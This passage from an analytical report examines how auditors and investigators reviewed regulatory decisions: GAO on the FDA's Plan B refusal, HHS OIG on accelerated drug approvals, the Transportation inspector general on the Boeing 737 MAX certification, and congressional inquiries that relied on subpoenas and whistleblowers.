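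Much of this argument was about which decisions to compare with the one on Plan B. It was an outlier among over-the-counter switches. It might have looked more ordinary among decisions on politically sensitive drugs of every kind, but GAO did not compile a list of those, and the FDA offered only two examples.

The FDA also objected to the tone of the passage on timing. It said that officials always discuss alternatives as a deadline approaches, and that the agency has not decided anything until it states its choice and reasons in a letter. By that definition, no decision could ever come too early, because the letter always comes last. GAO answered that it had never asserted an early decision and had only reported what officials told it, which conceded that it had not established when the decision was made.

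Finally, the FDA denied that Galson's rationale was novel. It said that every switch involves questions about behaviour, such as whether people can diagnose themselves and follow a label, and that the sponsor's own study had asked about condom use. GAO agreed that it needed to be clearer and rewrote the passage to explain that the rationale was novel because Galson had distinguished adolescents by their cognitive maturity and, on that ground, refused to rely on data from older ones. GAO also removed the word "refused" from its statement that three directors had refused to sign the letter. One of them had told GAO that she was offered the chance to sign and declined, but the FDA said that Galson had asked none of them because he knew they disagreed.

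### What the court heard

GAO did not examine events after 6 May 2004 or any communications between the FDA and other executive agencies. It gave no reason for excluding the communications. It had dropped its lawsuit over the Vice President's energy task force the year before it began its Plan B review, so it may have been reluctant to enter another dispute over White House records.

A lawsuit filled some of the gaps in GAO's account. In January 2005, the FDA was sued by groups and individuals who wanted open sales and whose allies had petitioned the agency for them in 2001. Korman ruled on the case, *Tummino v. Torti*, in the federal district court in Brooklyn in 2009. His ruling drew on depositions from many of the officials in GAO's account, including McClellan and Crawford, whom GAO had been unable to interview.

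McClellan had discussed the application with a White House domestic policy adviser on the day the sponsor filed it, and he testified that he had given White House policy staff several updates. Kweder testified that Woodcock had told her the White House was involved in the decision. Florence Houn, who directed one of the two reviewing offices, recalled Woodcock saying that a refusal was needed to appease the administration's constituents. According to Jenkins, Galson had said he felt he had no choice and was not sure he would keep his job if he disagreed.

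Some of this is second-hand, because Kweder and Houn were reporting what Woodcock had told them about other people's motives. But the evidence of bad faith was consistent across several witnesses, and Korman described it as unrebutted. He concluded that political pressure had influenced the FDA, set aside its denial of the petition and sent the matter back for reconsideration.

One of GAO's benchmarks was the committee vote, which it treated as independent advice. Officials testified in their depositions that the commissioner's office had placed several people on one of the two committees for "balance of opinion" and rejected qualified candidates whom the centre had proposed. The vote of 23 to 4 is more impressive given those appointments, but an auditor who compares decisions with committee votes would do well to check how the agency chose the committee.

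GAO's other limit, its cut-off date, also excluded important events. In early 2005 Galson was ready to approve sales to women of 17 and over, but Crawford, by then acting commissioner, took the decision away from him. Galson knew of no other head of the drug centre who had lost a decision this way. Work on the application then stopped for seven months. Korman also found signs that the FDA had twice acted on Plan B mainly to ease a commissioner's Senate confirmation.

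Courts normally judge an agency on the record it compiled, and look beyond that record only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. In 2006 a magistrate judge found such a showing and listed GAO's findings among his grounds. Korman relied on the same comparison, but overstated it when he wrote that the FDA had followed its committees on every switch for a decade, which overlooks Aleve. GAO could not explain the refusal, but it had shown that the refusal needed explaining, which helped the plaintiffs obtain the testimony.

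### Drugs approved on early evidence

The inspector general's comparison covered many more decisions. To win ordinary approval, a sponsor has to show that a drug benefits patients, usually by measuring how they feel, function or survive, which can take years. Since 1992 the FDA has also had an accelerated approval pathway for serious diseases, intended especially for patients without good alternatives. It lets the sponsor rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the benefit itself, such as tumour shrinkage in place of longer survival. The effect on the surrogate has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, but neither federal law nor the FDA specifies how likely that is.

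The sponsor must then complete a confirmatory trial, but patients can take the drug in the meantime. In its 2022 report *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns*, the inspector general's office, HHS OIG, found that more than a third of the approvals with unfinished trials were past the trials' original completion dates, four of them by over five years. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

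In 2021 the FDA used its accelerated approval pathway to approve the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab (Aduhelm). Its statisticians had objected, and its advisory committee had rejected the main evidence. The uproar led HHS OIG to produce *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, a companion to the study of late trials, published in January 2025.

By the end of 2021 the drug centre had granted accelerated approval to 278 drugs. HHS OIG chose ten of them because people it interviewed had raised concerns about them, and drew 14 at random from the remaining 268. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, choosing the ten was fire-alarm oversight and sampling the 14 was police-patrol oversight. HHS OIG obtained the administrative file and any advisory committee records for all 24.

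HHS OIG then looked for outliers in three areas. It checked whether the sponsor and the FDA had kept to the original plan for analysing the trials, because anyone who picks a measure after seeing the results can often find one that makes the drug look better. It looked for objections from reviewers and committees. It also counted the meetings between the FDA and each sponsor and noted how well the agency had recorded them. HHS OIG stated that it had not independently assessed the FDA's decisions. It also did not test for compliance, because the FDA has wide latitude on this pathway and can lawfully grant an unusual approval.

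### The three outliers

Twenty-one of the 24 approvals raised no concerns of the aducanumab kind. The other three were aducanumab itself, eteplirsen and hydroxyprogesterone caproate (HPC).

Aducanumab's sponsor ran two identical trials to test whether the drug slowed cognitive decline, and stopped both when an early analysis suggested that it might not. In the final data, only one trial looked successful. The sponsor had been seeking ordinary approval, and the FDA worked with it to explain the conflicting results. The FDA then ran a new analysis, which the original plan had not included, of whether the drug reduced amyloid plaques (protein deposits in the brain), and granted accelerated approval on that basis.

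The Office of Biostatistics opposed any approval, while the lead clinical reviewer and the clinical pharmacologists supported ordinary approval. The head of the drug centre and the director of the Office of New Drugs both wrote memoranda in favour of accelerated approval, which HHS OIG found in no other file in the sample. The advisory committee had voted heavily against treating the successful trial as proof that the drug worked. It was more positive about the drug's effect on plaques, with five members voting yes and six uncertain. The FDA never asked the committee to vote on accelerated approval, and three members resigned in protest after the agency granted it.

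Eteplirsen treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Its sponsor hoped to show that the drug helped patients move better. The FDA found the movement data unreliable and steered the sponsor towards a surrogate measure, production of the muscle protein dystrophin. The review team concluded that the increase in dystrophin was too small to predict a benefit. The head of the drug centre disagreed, citing the lack of other treatments and a fear that the sponsor would run out of money for research on similar drugs. The director of the office running the review filed a formal dispute, the only internal one in the 24 files, and complained that the head of the centre had made clear that they intended to approve the drug whatever the team concluded. The commissioner upheld the approval in 2016. The advisory committee had narrowly judged the evidence insufficient, and three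 of the six members who voted for the drug were patient or consumer representatives.

HPC, sold as Makena, was meant to prevent premature births. Reviewers doubted both the surrogate, a reduction in births before a certain week of pregnancy, and the reliance on a single trial. The FDA declined to approve the drug until it had more data, and the sponsor lost a formal dispute over that decision. After three rounds of review, the statistical reviewer accepted that a confirmatory trial would settle most of the remaining doubts. The FDA approved HPC in 2011 with the support of its reviewers and its committee. HHS OIG counted the approval as an outlier because of the unusual number of rounds and how serious the reviewers' doubts were. It could equally be an example of reviewers holding out until they got most of what they wanted.

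Yet HPC is the only one of the three drugs that a confirmatory trial has clearly discredited. The trial failed in 2019, and the FDA withdrew the approval in 2023. Aducanumab's sponsor stopped selling the drug in 2024 and ended its confirmatory trial before it gave an answer. Lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid plaques, has shown a clinical benefit, which lends some support to the surrogate. Eteplirsen's trial was due in 2021 and was still unfinished in January 2025. An irregular process was therefore a poor guide to which drug would fail. HHS OIG did not report how the other 21 drugs had fared, so its work cannot show whether the outliers did worse than the rest.

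### When an outlier becomes a precedent

Three of the 21 approvals without concerns were also for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Between 2019 and 2021 the FDA approved golodirsen, viltolarsen and casimersen based on the same surrogate as eteplirsen, with similar effects, and cited eteplirsen's approval as precedent. It approved golodirsen, the first of the three, only after the sponsor won a formal appeal. A clinical reviewer of one of the drugs found no clear evidence that its effect met the "reasonably likely" standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals.

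The method has a serious weakness, which is that a regulator that lowers its standard once will produce an outlier, but if it keeps the standard low, the outliers disappear. HHS OIG flagged eteplirsen because the decision departed from custom. The later approvals looked normal because they followed the custom that eteplirsen had helped to create, although a reviewer had much the same doubt about the evidence. An auditor could guard against this by comparing new decisions with those made before the change or with the statutory standard, though the second comparison would mean judging the science after all.

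A table in the HHS OIG report raises a smaller doubt about the count. It lists mafenide acetate, a treatment for bacterial infection approved in 1998, as a drug whose advisory committee did not support approval. But the text includes mafenide among the 21 approvals without concerns and describes the committees for those drugs as favourable. Either the table is wrong or HHS OIG excused the case for a reason it did not give.

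### What the meeting records could show

HHS OIG identified 152 meetings between the FDA and sponsors across the 24 files. The FDA had full minutes for half of them. It had only a brief summary of another 26%, often inside a longer history of the drug's development. The remaining 24% appeared only as references, such as a reviewer's remark that a follow-up meeting took place on a certain date. Someone reading the file later could not tell what the participants discussed at those meetings or whether it influenced the approval.

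These figures are a little uncertain. The meeting counts in the table at the end of the report add up to 112. Leaving out the meetings that appear only as references would bring 152 down to about 116, which still does not match. For aducanumab, the text gives 13 meetings but the table gives eight.

Aducanumab stood out because some meetings seemed to be missing from its file altogether. HHS OIG knew this only because a congressional inquiry with far wider access to documents had counted many more meetings. No one had investigated the other 23 drugs in the same way, and HHS OIG acknowledged that it could not tell whether their files had similar gaps. On this point, then, it had not really compared aducanumab with its peers.

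### What 14 random files can prove

HHS OIG's report has a title ending "in 3 of 24 Drugs Reviewed", and its account of its methods confirms that all three outliers were among the ten drugs it had chosen on purpose, which people had complained about. None of the 14 drugs drawn at random was an outlier, so the overall rate of 12.5% does not show that one accelerated approval in eight is troubling.

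In seven of the ten cases, HHS OIG found nothing in the file like the problems with aducanumab, so most of the complaints it followed up did not reveal an unusual process. The approvals may still have been bad, because HHS OIG did not examine whether they were justified.

Only the 14 random files are evidence about the pathway as a whole, and finding no concerns in them does not mean there are none in all 268. If a share *p* of all the approvals would raise concerns, the chance that one random file raises none is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 14 raise none is roughly (1 − *p*)^14.

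| Share of approvals that would raise concerns | Chance that 14 random files are all clean |
|---|---|
| 1% | 87% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 19% | 5% |
| 25% | 2% |

Statisticians commonly rule out a value if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^14 equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 0.19. So the random files are compatible with anything from no further troubling approvals to a rate of about 19%, or some 50 of the 268 drugs. If one in 20 approvals were troubling, a random draw of 14 files would miss all of them about half the time. To lower the upper limit to 5%, HHS OIG would have needed nearly 60 clean files.

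Even the 19% is approximate. Only seven of the 14 randomly chosen drugs were for cancer, although most accelerated approvals up to then had been for cancer. If HHS OIG sampled cancer and non-cancer drugs separately, as the even split suggests, the sample does not reflect the pathway's mix of drugs. Taken alone, the seven cancer files, none of them troubling, are consistent with a rate of up to about 35% among cancer drugs. The 19% limit also depends on HHS OIG having classified every file correctly. If just one of the 14 should have been counted as troubling, the upper limit for the whole pathway would rise to about 30%.

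GAO did not have this problem with Plan B because it looked at all 68 switch decisions rather than a sample. It could do so because it compared simple features, such as who had signed a letter and how a committee had voted. HHS OIG had to read the reviews in each file to find out who had objected and why, which is slow work for 24 drugs and would be much slower for 278.

### What the inspector general asked for

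In one of its two recommendations, HHS OIG asked the FDA to specify when its accelerated approval council must advise on an application. Congress created the council in 2022, with senior officials from several FDA centres, to keep use of the pathway consistent. HHS OIG suggested consulting it when reviewers cannot agree, when an advisory committee has serious doubts or when a sponsor relies on analyses outside its original plan.

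The FDA rejected the idea, saying that leaders from other centres would waste scarce time on drugs they did not know. It also feared that a centre director who had advised on a drug could not later stand in for the commissioner if the sponsor appealed against the drug's withdrawal. It was willing to have the reviewing centre's own leaders advise instead. That would have added little in the two most disputed cases, because the head of the drug centre had personally backed both aducanumab and eteplirsen.

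HHS OIG replied that three cases in 24 did not suggest a heavy burden. It had picked ten of the 24 because of complaints, so the overall burden was probably lighter than in this sample.

HHS OIG also recommended that the FDA make sure its files properly document meetings with sponsors. The FDA agreed but said it had already updated its procedures and needed to do nothing more. HHS OIG closed both recommendations in May 2026, recording the one on meetings as implemented and the one on the council as unimplemented.

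## The inspector general's audits of the 737 MAX certification

Auditors can compare a regulator's decisions with one another only if it makes many similar ones. The FAA certifies few airliners, and certifying a major one typically takes about five years. After the two 737 MAX crashes, the Department of Transportation's office of inspector general (OIG) instead reconstructed a single certification, from Boeing's application in 2012 to the FAA's approval in March 2017. It concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA had badly misunderstood MCAS, the software that contributed to both crashes. The OIG had also audited the FAA's supervision of manufacturers twice before the crashes. During the second audit, OIG staff visited Boeing while the FAA was still reviewing the MAX.

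### Certification and delegation

A manufacturer seeking approval for a new design must show that it complies with hundreds of detailed federal regulations. The FAA can examine the supporting tests and analysis thoroughly, check a few calculations or accept a report at face value, according to the Department of Transportation inspector general's *FAA Needs To Strengthen Its Risk Assessment and Oversight Approach* (2011).

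The MAX was the fourth generation of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, so Boeing applied to amend the existing certificate and did not have to qualify the MAX as an entirely new design. Under the Changed Product Rule, the FAA assesses the parts that have changed and the parts those changes affect, and does not have to reassess the rest. Even a changed part may sometimes qualify under an older version of the regulations.

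The FAA also left most of the checking to Boeing. US law lets the agency delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own staff, and since 2009 companies have done this work under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. These employees, known as unit members, decide whether a design complies with the regulations, and must do so independently of their employer. The FAA used to approve each unit member. Under the programme, it approves the company's selection process, and the company chooses the members.

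Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reported that the Boeing organisation that did this work had 1,500 employees, while the FAA office that dealt with it had 47, of whom 25 were engineers and technical project managers. Boeing's share of the work rose from a third to nearly 90% in three years, according to the inspector general's charts described by Negroni in *Investigation Shows Early Deception by Boeing on 737 Max*.

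MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing originally designed the software for high-speed wind-up turns. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds to counter the aircraft's tendency to pitch up, and gave it more power to turn the nose down. On both fatal flights, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The FAA (2022) later listed three safety issues with the original design, which were its use of a single sensor, its ability to reset and repeat a command, and its authority over the trim, which sets the aircraft's balance in pitch.

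### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The transportation secretary, Elaine Chao, asked for the audit on 19 March 2019, nine days after the second crash. According to Department of Transportation OIG (2020), she wanted an "objective and detailed factual history" of the certification. Several members of Congress, including the chairmen of the House transportation committee and its aviation subcommittee, sent their own requests and also wanted the inspector general to examine the FAA's reliance on delegation and its actions after the crashes. The inspector general's office completed a timeline in June 2020. It left recommendations to later reports because Chao had asked for a history.

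The auditors used Boeing's briefings and certification documents, and interviewed FAA certification engineers, managers and the official who had approved changes to the pilots' manuals. The Senate Commerce Committee later alleged in a report that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review.

The misunderstanding began with how Boeing introduced MCAS. It presented the software as a change to speed trim, a function the 737 already had, and the FAA concentrated on the engines, spoilers and landing gear, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). One 482-slide presentation had two lines on MCAS, Insurance Journal (2020) reported. Boeing also gave the system a less critical safety rating, which allowed it to avoid more complex assessments.

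Boeing did not send the FAA documents detailing the changes it made to MCAS in 2016. The agency's flight-test staff knew about the changes, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots needed did not, according to *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2020). Soon afterwards, the FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manuals and training materials. The official who approved the removal told the auditors that nobody had mentioned the changes.

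The FAA first analysed MCAS in detail in January 2019, more than two months after the first crash. Several of its certification engineers told the auditors that they had not had a full picture of how the system worked until then, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. The agency concluded that even an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment. Managers were still reviewing a draft of this analysis when the second aircraft crashed. They never finalised it, telling the inspector general that they "considered it overtaken by events".

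Boeing's silence therefore explains only part of the failure. FAA pilots test-flying the MAX in the summer of 2016 knew that MCAS now worked at lower speeds. Gates reported that Boeing also mentioned the change in briefings to other FAA staff, but played down its significance. According to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021), the FAA conceded in its response to the timeline that communication had also failed inside the agency. Finding this gap required interviews, because the certification engineers could hardly have recorded in their file what nobody had told them.

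### The finding that everyone followed the process

In its second report, in February 2021, the Department of Transportation OIG found that the FAA and Boeing had "followed the established certification process" but that the process had serious limitations. The FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an existing model. The agency also relied on the manufacturer to identify which changes were significant. Boeing did not identify MCAS as one of them, so the FAA did not focus on it.

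One of the report's 14 recommendations suggests how this could be true even though Boeing failed to document the 2016 changes. The inspector general asked the FAA to set up a process for manufacturers to report changes to their safety assessments, which implies that the existing requirements were inadequate or missing. If so, Boeing could have completed every required step without reporting the 2016 changes, the most important fact about MCAS.

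The inspector general also criticised how delegation worked at Boeing. FAA engineers struggled to combine their own certification work with supervising the company, in a culture that the report, as quoted by Gates, called "driven by the demand to meet certification schedules". Boeing managers had pressed members of the company unit that assessed designs for the FAA to find designs compliant without giving them enough time for review. Some unit members also finalised details of the designs they assessed, and the inspector general recommended examining this possible conflict of interest. These arrangements were part of the established process, so an audit that checked only for compliance with that process would have missed them.

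Politicians could use the finding to defend the agency. When the timeline came out in 2020, Sam Graves and Garret Graves, two senior Republicans on the House transportation committee, stressed that it showed the FAA's process "was followed" (AJOT, *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*). The committee's Democratic chairman, Peter DeFazio, thought it reinforced the committee's findings about "Boeing's efforts to conceal critical information from regulators", as Shepardson reported. Both readings can be right, because the FAA could have followed its process even if Boeing misled it.

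The auditors could criticise the rules because they knew from the crashes which system to examine. In 2017, an auditor who was not an engineer would have had little reason to suspect that MCAS deserved more attention.

The inspector general later examined how the FAA had assessed the risks after the crashes and returned the MAX to service. According to HSToday, the office again found that the agency's steps after the crashes were in line with its process, and it made seven recommendations.

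### What the engineers could judge

In June 2019 the FAA had set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, whose members had the technical knowledge to question the design. The 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, including those of the European Union, China and Indonesia. Their chair was Christopher Hart, a former head of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. The FAA asked the panel to assess whether Boeing had shown that the flight control system complied with the regulations, which is a question for a merits review.

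The panel's members met for four weeks in total, heard from FAA and Boeing staff, and spent two weeks reviewing compliance documents held by Boeing. Delegation leaves much of the evidence with the manufacturer rather than in the FAA's administrative file. The panel submitted its findings in October 2019, 16 months before the inspector general's second report.

The panel and the inspector general largely agreed about the process. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the Changed Product Rule and that the rule worked for individual changes. But it found that the rule did not adequately address the cumulative effect of many changes, how systems interact or how people use them.

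The panel could also judge the engineering analysis. It found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents it submitted to the FAA. Boeing had reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft configuration without adequately checking whether they suited the new one. The documents were so fragmented that the panel struggled to assess whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance. The panel asked the FAA to look again at three regulations, on flight guidance, the flight manual and stall tests.

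Boeing's hazard assessment assumed, based on FAA guidance, that a pilot would act immediately to reduce high control forces, for example by re-trimming the aircraft. The crews on the two fatal flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The guidance was a poor prediction of what pilots would do in a cockpit full of alarms. Hart wrote in his covering letter that compliance with every applicable regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety".

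The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not think extensive delegation was dangerous in itself, provided the regulator stayed closely enough involved. In this case the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Some engineers in the agency's Boeing office had limited experience with key technical aspects of the MAX. The panel also mentioned reported signs of undue pressure on unit members working on the MAX, whereas the inspector general's timeline had not linked its evidence of pressure specifically to that aircraft.

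The panel had expertise, but it was less independent than an inspector general. The FAA chose its subject, received its findings and supplied some of its members, though none of them had worked on certifying the MAX. The FAA also excluded the decision on returning the aircraft to service from the panel's scope. The foreign members made the panel less dependent on the agency, since their authorities had to decide for themselves whether the MAX could fly in their airspace. The FAA had asked the panel to consider maintenance, but it had no maintenance experts and reached no conclusion on the subject.

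An audit office can hire engineers. The inspector general had used aviation consultants in both of its earlier audits of delegation, though to help assess the FAA's oversight rather than the design of an aircraft.

### The audits before the crashes

The first of these audits, in 2011, began with a request from Representative Daniel Lipinski, who worried that companies were choosing their own unit members with little FAA oversight. The auditors examined the results of the FAA's own audits from 2005 to 2008 and found 45 cases that suggested the agency had not carefully reviewed a company's certification plan in advance. In one, an FAA engineer failed to notice that a plan did not show compliance with regulations on flight controls.

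The Department of Transportation OIG also described a unit member who declared a fuel system compliant although, according to FAA engineers, the rules made clear it was not. The engineers wanted the company to remove his authority, but the company disagreed, and he kept approving certification data for nearly a year before the company temporarily suspended him. The FAA removed him permanently only after the auditors visited.

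The FAA had a system for directing its engineers to the riskiest projects, but the system tended to rate projects as low-risk regardless of what the engineers entered, even when a company had little experience with the design. The agency withdrew the system for revision in August 2009, and engineers went back to using their own judgement.

DeFazio, who did not yet chair the House committee, requested the second audit. It ran from May 2014 to August 2015, in the middle of the MAX certification, and its auditors visited six companies and the FAA offices that supervised them. According to the Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015), the FAA's model for estimating staffing needs left out the agency's Boeing office. The FAA therefore did not know whether it had enough people there.

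Much of the FAA's supervision was about paperwork. The auditors reviewed 123 FAA findings at five companies and judged about half of them minor. One, about informal notes left in a project folder, took the company and the FAA more than a year to resolve. Across the six oversight teams, 44% of the inspectors and engineers did not complete the required minimum number of inspections in 2014. One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 unit members and reviewed the work of nine, though the inspector general's statistician thought an adequate sample would be almost 60. Four companies' internal audits recorded employees' concerns about undue pressure, but the FAA's offices did not consistently use such audits to decide where to look.

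Both audits described weaknesses that later contributed to the FAA overlooking MCAS, but neither mentioned the MAX. The auditors studied how the FAA supervised delegated work, so in 2015 they read procedures manuals, internal audits and the qualifications of unit members. They did not assess whether any design was safe. They also rarely named the company involved in a finding, so most readers could not tell which problems existed at Boeing.

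The auditors visited Boeing partly by luck. They had picked five of the six companies at random from 46 and added one to cover engine manufacturing. If each of the 46 was equally likely to be picked, Boeing had about a one in nine chance. Random sampling is a sensible way to describe a whole programme, but it could easily have missed the only company large enough to need its own FAA office, and the auditors were criticising the FAA for not concentrating on the highest risks.

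A third audit, in January 2016, was more relevant to the danger that MCAS would pose. In *Perspectives on Overseeing the Safety of the U.S. Air Transportation System*, Scovel (2019) reminded senators that his office had noted accidents in which pilots accustomed to automation made mistakes when something unexpected happened. Those accidents were a reason to doubt Boeing's assumption that pilots would correct a fault at once. But the audit covered airlines' use of automation and their pilot training, and the certification engineers who might have applied its findings to MCAS did not know how far Boeing had expanded the system.

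The auditors finished their work on delegation in August 2015, before Boeing changed the MCAS software in 2016. To give a specific warning about MCAS, they would have had to return while the certification was still under way, ask the FAA's test pilots what had changed, and find that the certification engineers had not heard about it. Someone would also have had to recognise why the change mattered.

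The FAA received a general warning before it certified the MAX. In September 2015 it promised to give its oversight teams risk-based tools by 31 March 2017. It approved the aircraft on 8 March 2017, so tools delivered on the deadline would have come too late. When Scovel testified after the second crash, the FAA planned to introduce its new oversight process by July 2019. At the same hearing, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, assured senators that the agency "retains strict oversight authority", according to POGO's *How the FAA Ceded Aviation Safety Oversight to Boeing*.

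Delivering the risk-based tool earlier might not have helped much. Such a tool can direct engineers to a dangerous system only if someone has entered the facts that make the system dangerous, and the FAA depended on Boeing for many of those facts. Based on Boeing's description, the tool would probably have ranked MCAS as a minor change to speed trim.

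## Parliamentary investigations with subpoenas and whistleblowers

Most of the facts that the FAA lacked about MCAS were in Boeing's records. Congressional committees asked Boeing for those records and the FAA for its file. Insiders at both organisations also gave the committees information that their employers had not volunteered.

Three US inquiries worked this way between 2019 and 2022. A House committee investigated the design and certification of the 737 MAX, and a Senate committee investigated the FAA's safety oversight more generally. Two other House committees jointly investigated the FDA's approval of aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm. All four committees could issue subpoenas, but they seem to have relied mainly on letters, with a subpoena as the implied next step.

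### Boeing's internal messages

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) completed an inquiry that had begun 18 months earlier, within days of the second crash. The committee sent 12 letters requesting records and received an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. It held five hearings and two dozen official interviews. Interviewees included the FAA's associate administrator for aviation safety and two Boeing managers who had run the MAX programme.

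The committee blamed the crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It found that Boeing had rejected an indicator light for MCAS and that the system did not meet its own design requirements. The MAX's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) called the 245-page report the most scathing account so far.

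The committee published the documents cited in its report and transcripts of its interviews online. According to the minutes of a June 2013 Boeing meeting, staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. They planned to treat it as an extension of speed trim instead, which may explain why Boeing described it that way to the FAA.

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. Every MAX has two of these sensors, but according to a fact sheet from the House Transportation Committee (2020), the failure of one set off MCAS on both fatal flights.

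The best-known message came from Mark Forkner, then the 737's chief technical pilot. In November 2016, after MCAS had behaved erratically in a simulator, he told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. The exchange concerned MCAS's activation at low speed, which Boeing later admitted keeping from the FAA. Forkner's lawyer said the message was about a faulty simulator, and a jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022. A private message can show what someone knew at the time, but it is weaker evidence of intent.

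The committee also released an FAA risk analysis from December 2018, after the first crash. The FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

An inspector general could also have subpoenaed Boeing's messages, but would have had more trouble publishing them. The committee's report identifies the executives who appear only by job title in Boeing's documents.

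The committee was less consistent on whether the MAX had complied with the regulations. Its report noted that Boeing and the FAA suggested it had, and argued that two crashes of "a compliant airplane" proved the regulatory system needed repair. But less than two weeks later, the fact sheet stated that relying on one sensor contradicted an FAA requirement. If that is right, the aircraft did not fully comply, and part of the blame shifts from the rules to the people who applied them. The committee had far more documents than the Joint Authorities Technical Review, but it needed engineering judgement to decide which account was correct.

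The report's broadest charge was "regulatory capture", meaning that the FAA had come to serve the industry it was supposed to regulate. The records support this less directly than they support the charge of concealment, since an agency may approve a dangerous design because it is too friendly with the manufacturer or because the manufacturer has misled it. The FAA's decision to leave the MAX in service after its own risk analysis is therefore better evidence of capture than its failure to examine MCAS before 2017, when its certification engineers did not know what the system could do.

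### Fifty-seven whistleblowers

The Senate Commerce Committee began its inquiry in April 2019, when whistleblowers contacted its staff about how the FAA trained its safety inspectors. Over 20 months, 57 whistleblowers came forward, and 16 of them agreed to be named. Many worked at the FAA, and most alleged that its managers favoured airlines and other operators over the agency's own inspectors. The committee's Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, released the report in December 2020. It covered airlines, cargo carriers and helicopter tours, and did not focus on the certification of the MAX.

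The whistleblowers let the committee check what the FAA told it. In April 2019 Wicker asked about claims that inspectors had not completed their training. Two days later Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, replied that all the flight inspectors on the board that evaluated the MAX were fully qualified. Such boards recommend how airlines should train pilots for a new aircraft. The committee later concluded that some of the inspectors were insufficiently trained and that Elwell's response had been misleading.

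Henry Kerner reached a similar view as head of the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles federal whistleblowers' disclosures. He wrote to the President in September 2019 that the FAA's answers to Congress appeared misleading about its employees' training and competency.

Whistleblowers can also supply technical evidence, though its quality varies. Boeing had assumed that pilots would take no more than four seconds to recognise a runaway stabiliser, which could be a sign that MCAS had activated. One whistleblower tested this assumption on three crews in a simulator. They took seven, nine and eleven seconds to identify the problem, and between 49 and 62 seconds to correct it. All three recovered the aircraft.

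The test used an older model of the 737 without MCAS, and three crews are too few to show how pilots generally react. The Senate Commerce Committee also reported the whistleblower's claim that reaction times were up to four times what Boeing assumed, but eleven seconds is less than three times Boeing's assumed four seconds. Even so, no crew reacted nearly as quickly as Boeing assumed, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review had criticised that assumption on other grounds.

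A more serious allegation concerned the tests that the FAA ran before letting the MAX fly again. The committee found that a Boeing employee had improperly influenced a simulator test of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. It wrote in the overview of its report that "at least one" FAA test pilot "appears to have been complicit", but in its list of findings it wrote without qualification that FAA test pilots "were complicit". The more cautious wording is easier to defend, because the committee acknowledged that missing documents and interviews had limited its work on this subject.

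The 57 whistleblowers chose to contact the committee, so they are not a fair sample of the FAA's staff, and their number does not show how common the problems were. They are mainly useful for showing investigators where to look. In 2008 an FAA inspector, Charalambe Boutris, alleged that Southwest Airlines had missed mandatory fuselage inspections on 46 aircraft. The Transportation Department's inspector general investigated and found that the FAA had let Southwest keep flying them for eight days after the airline reported the lapse. The overdue inspections found significant cracks in five of the aircraft.

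FAA employees took a risk when they raised safety concerns. In the Southwest case, the inspector general had found that one whistleblower lost his oversight duties for five months because of an unsubstantiated complaint that turned out to come from an airline employee. The inspector general recommended an independent office to investigate employees' safety concerns. Congress required one in 2012, but the FAA persuaded Congress to accept one of the agency's existing offices instead.

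The Senate Commerce Committee found that this office often sent complaints back to the part of the FAA they were about. According to documents the committee reviewed, one of the office's investigators admitted in 2014 to targeting whistleblowers and boasted about how many had been fired.

The office did sometimes confront the agency's leaders. Southwest had bought 88 aircraft from foreign airlines and put them into service based on deficient information. In October 2019 the office's director urged the FAA's new head, Steve Dickson, to ground those that had still not been inspected. Dickson refused and gave the airline several more months. The committee published the director's memo, which the public would probably not have seen otherwise.

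After control of the Senate changed, the Commerce Committee's Democratic staff continued the work. Their *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) drew on accounts from seven people from the FAA, Boeing and the engine maker GE, all of whom agreed to be named. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, described a colleague's warning that the lithium-ion battery on Boeing's 787 could cause a catastrophic fire without a fireproof enclosure. The FAA grounded the 787 after battery fires, and the changes it required included a steel box around the battery, as Collins's colleague had proposed. The warning is unusually strong whistleblower evidence because it came before the failure.

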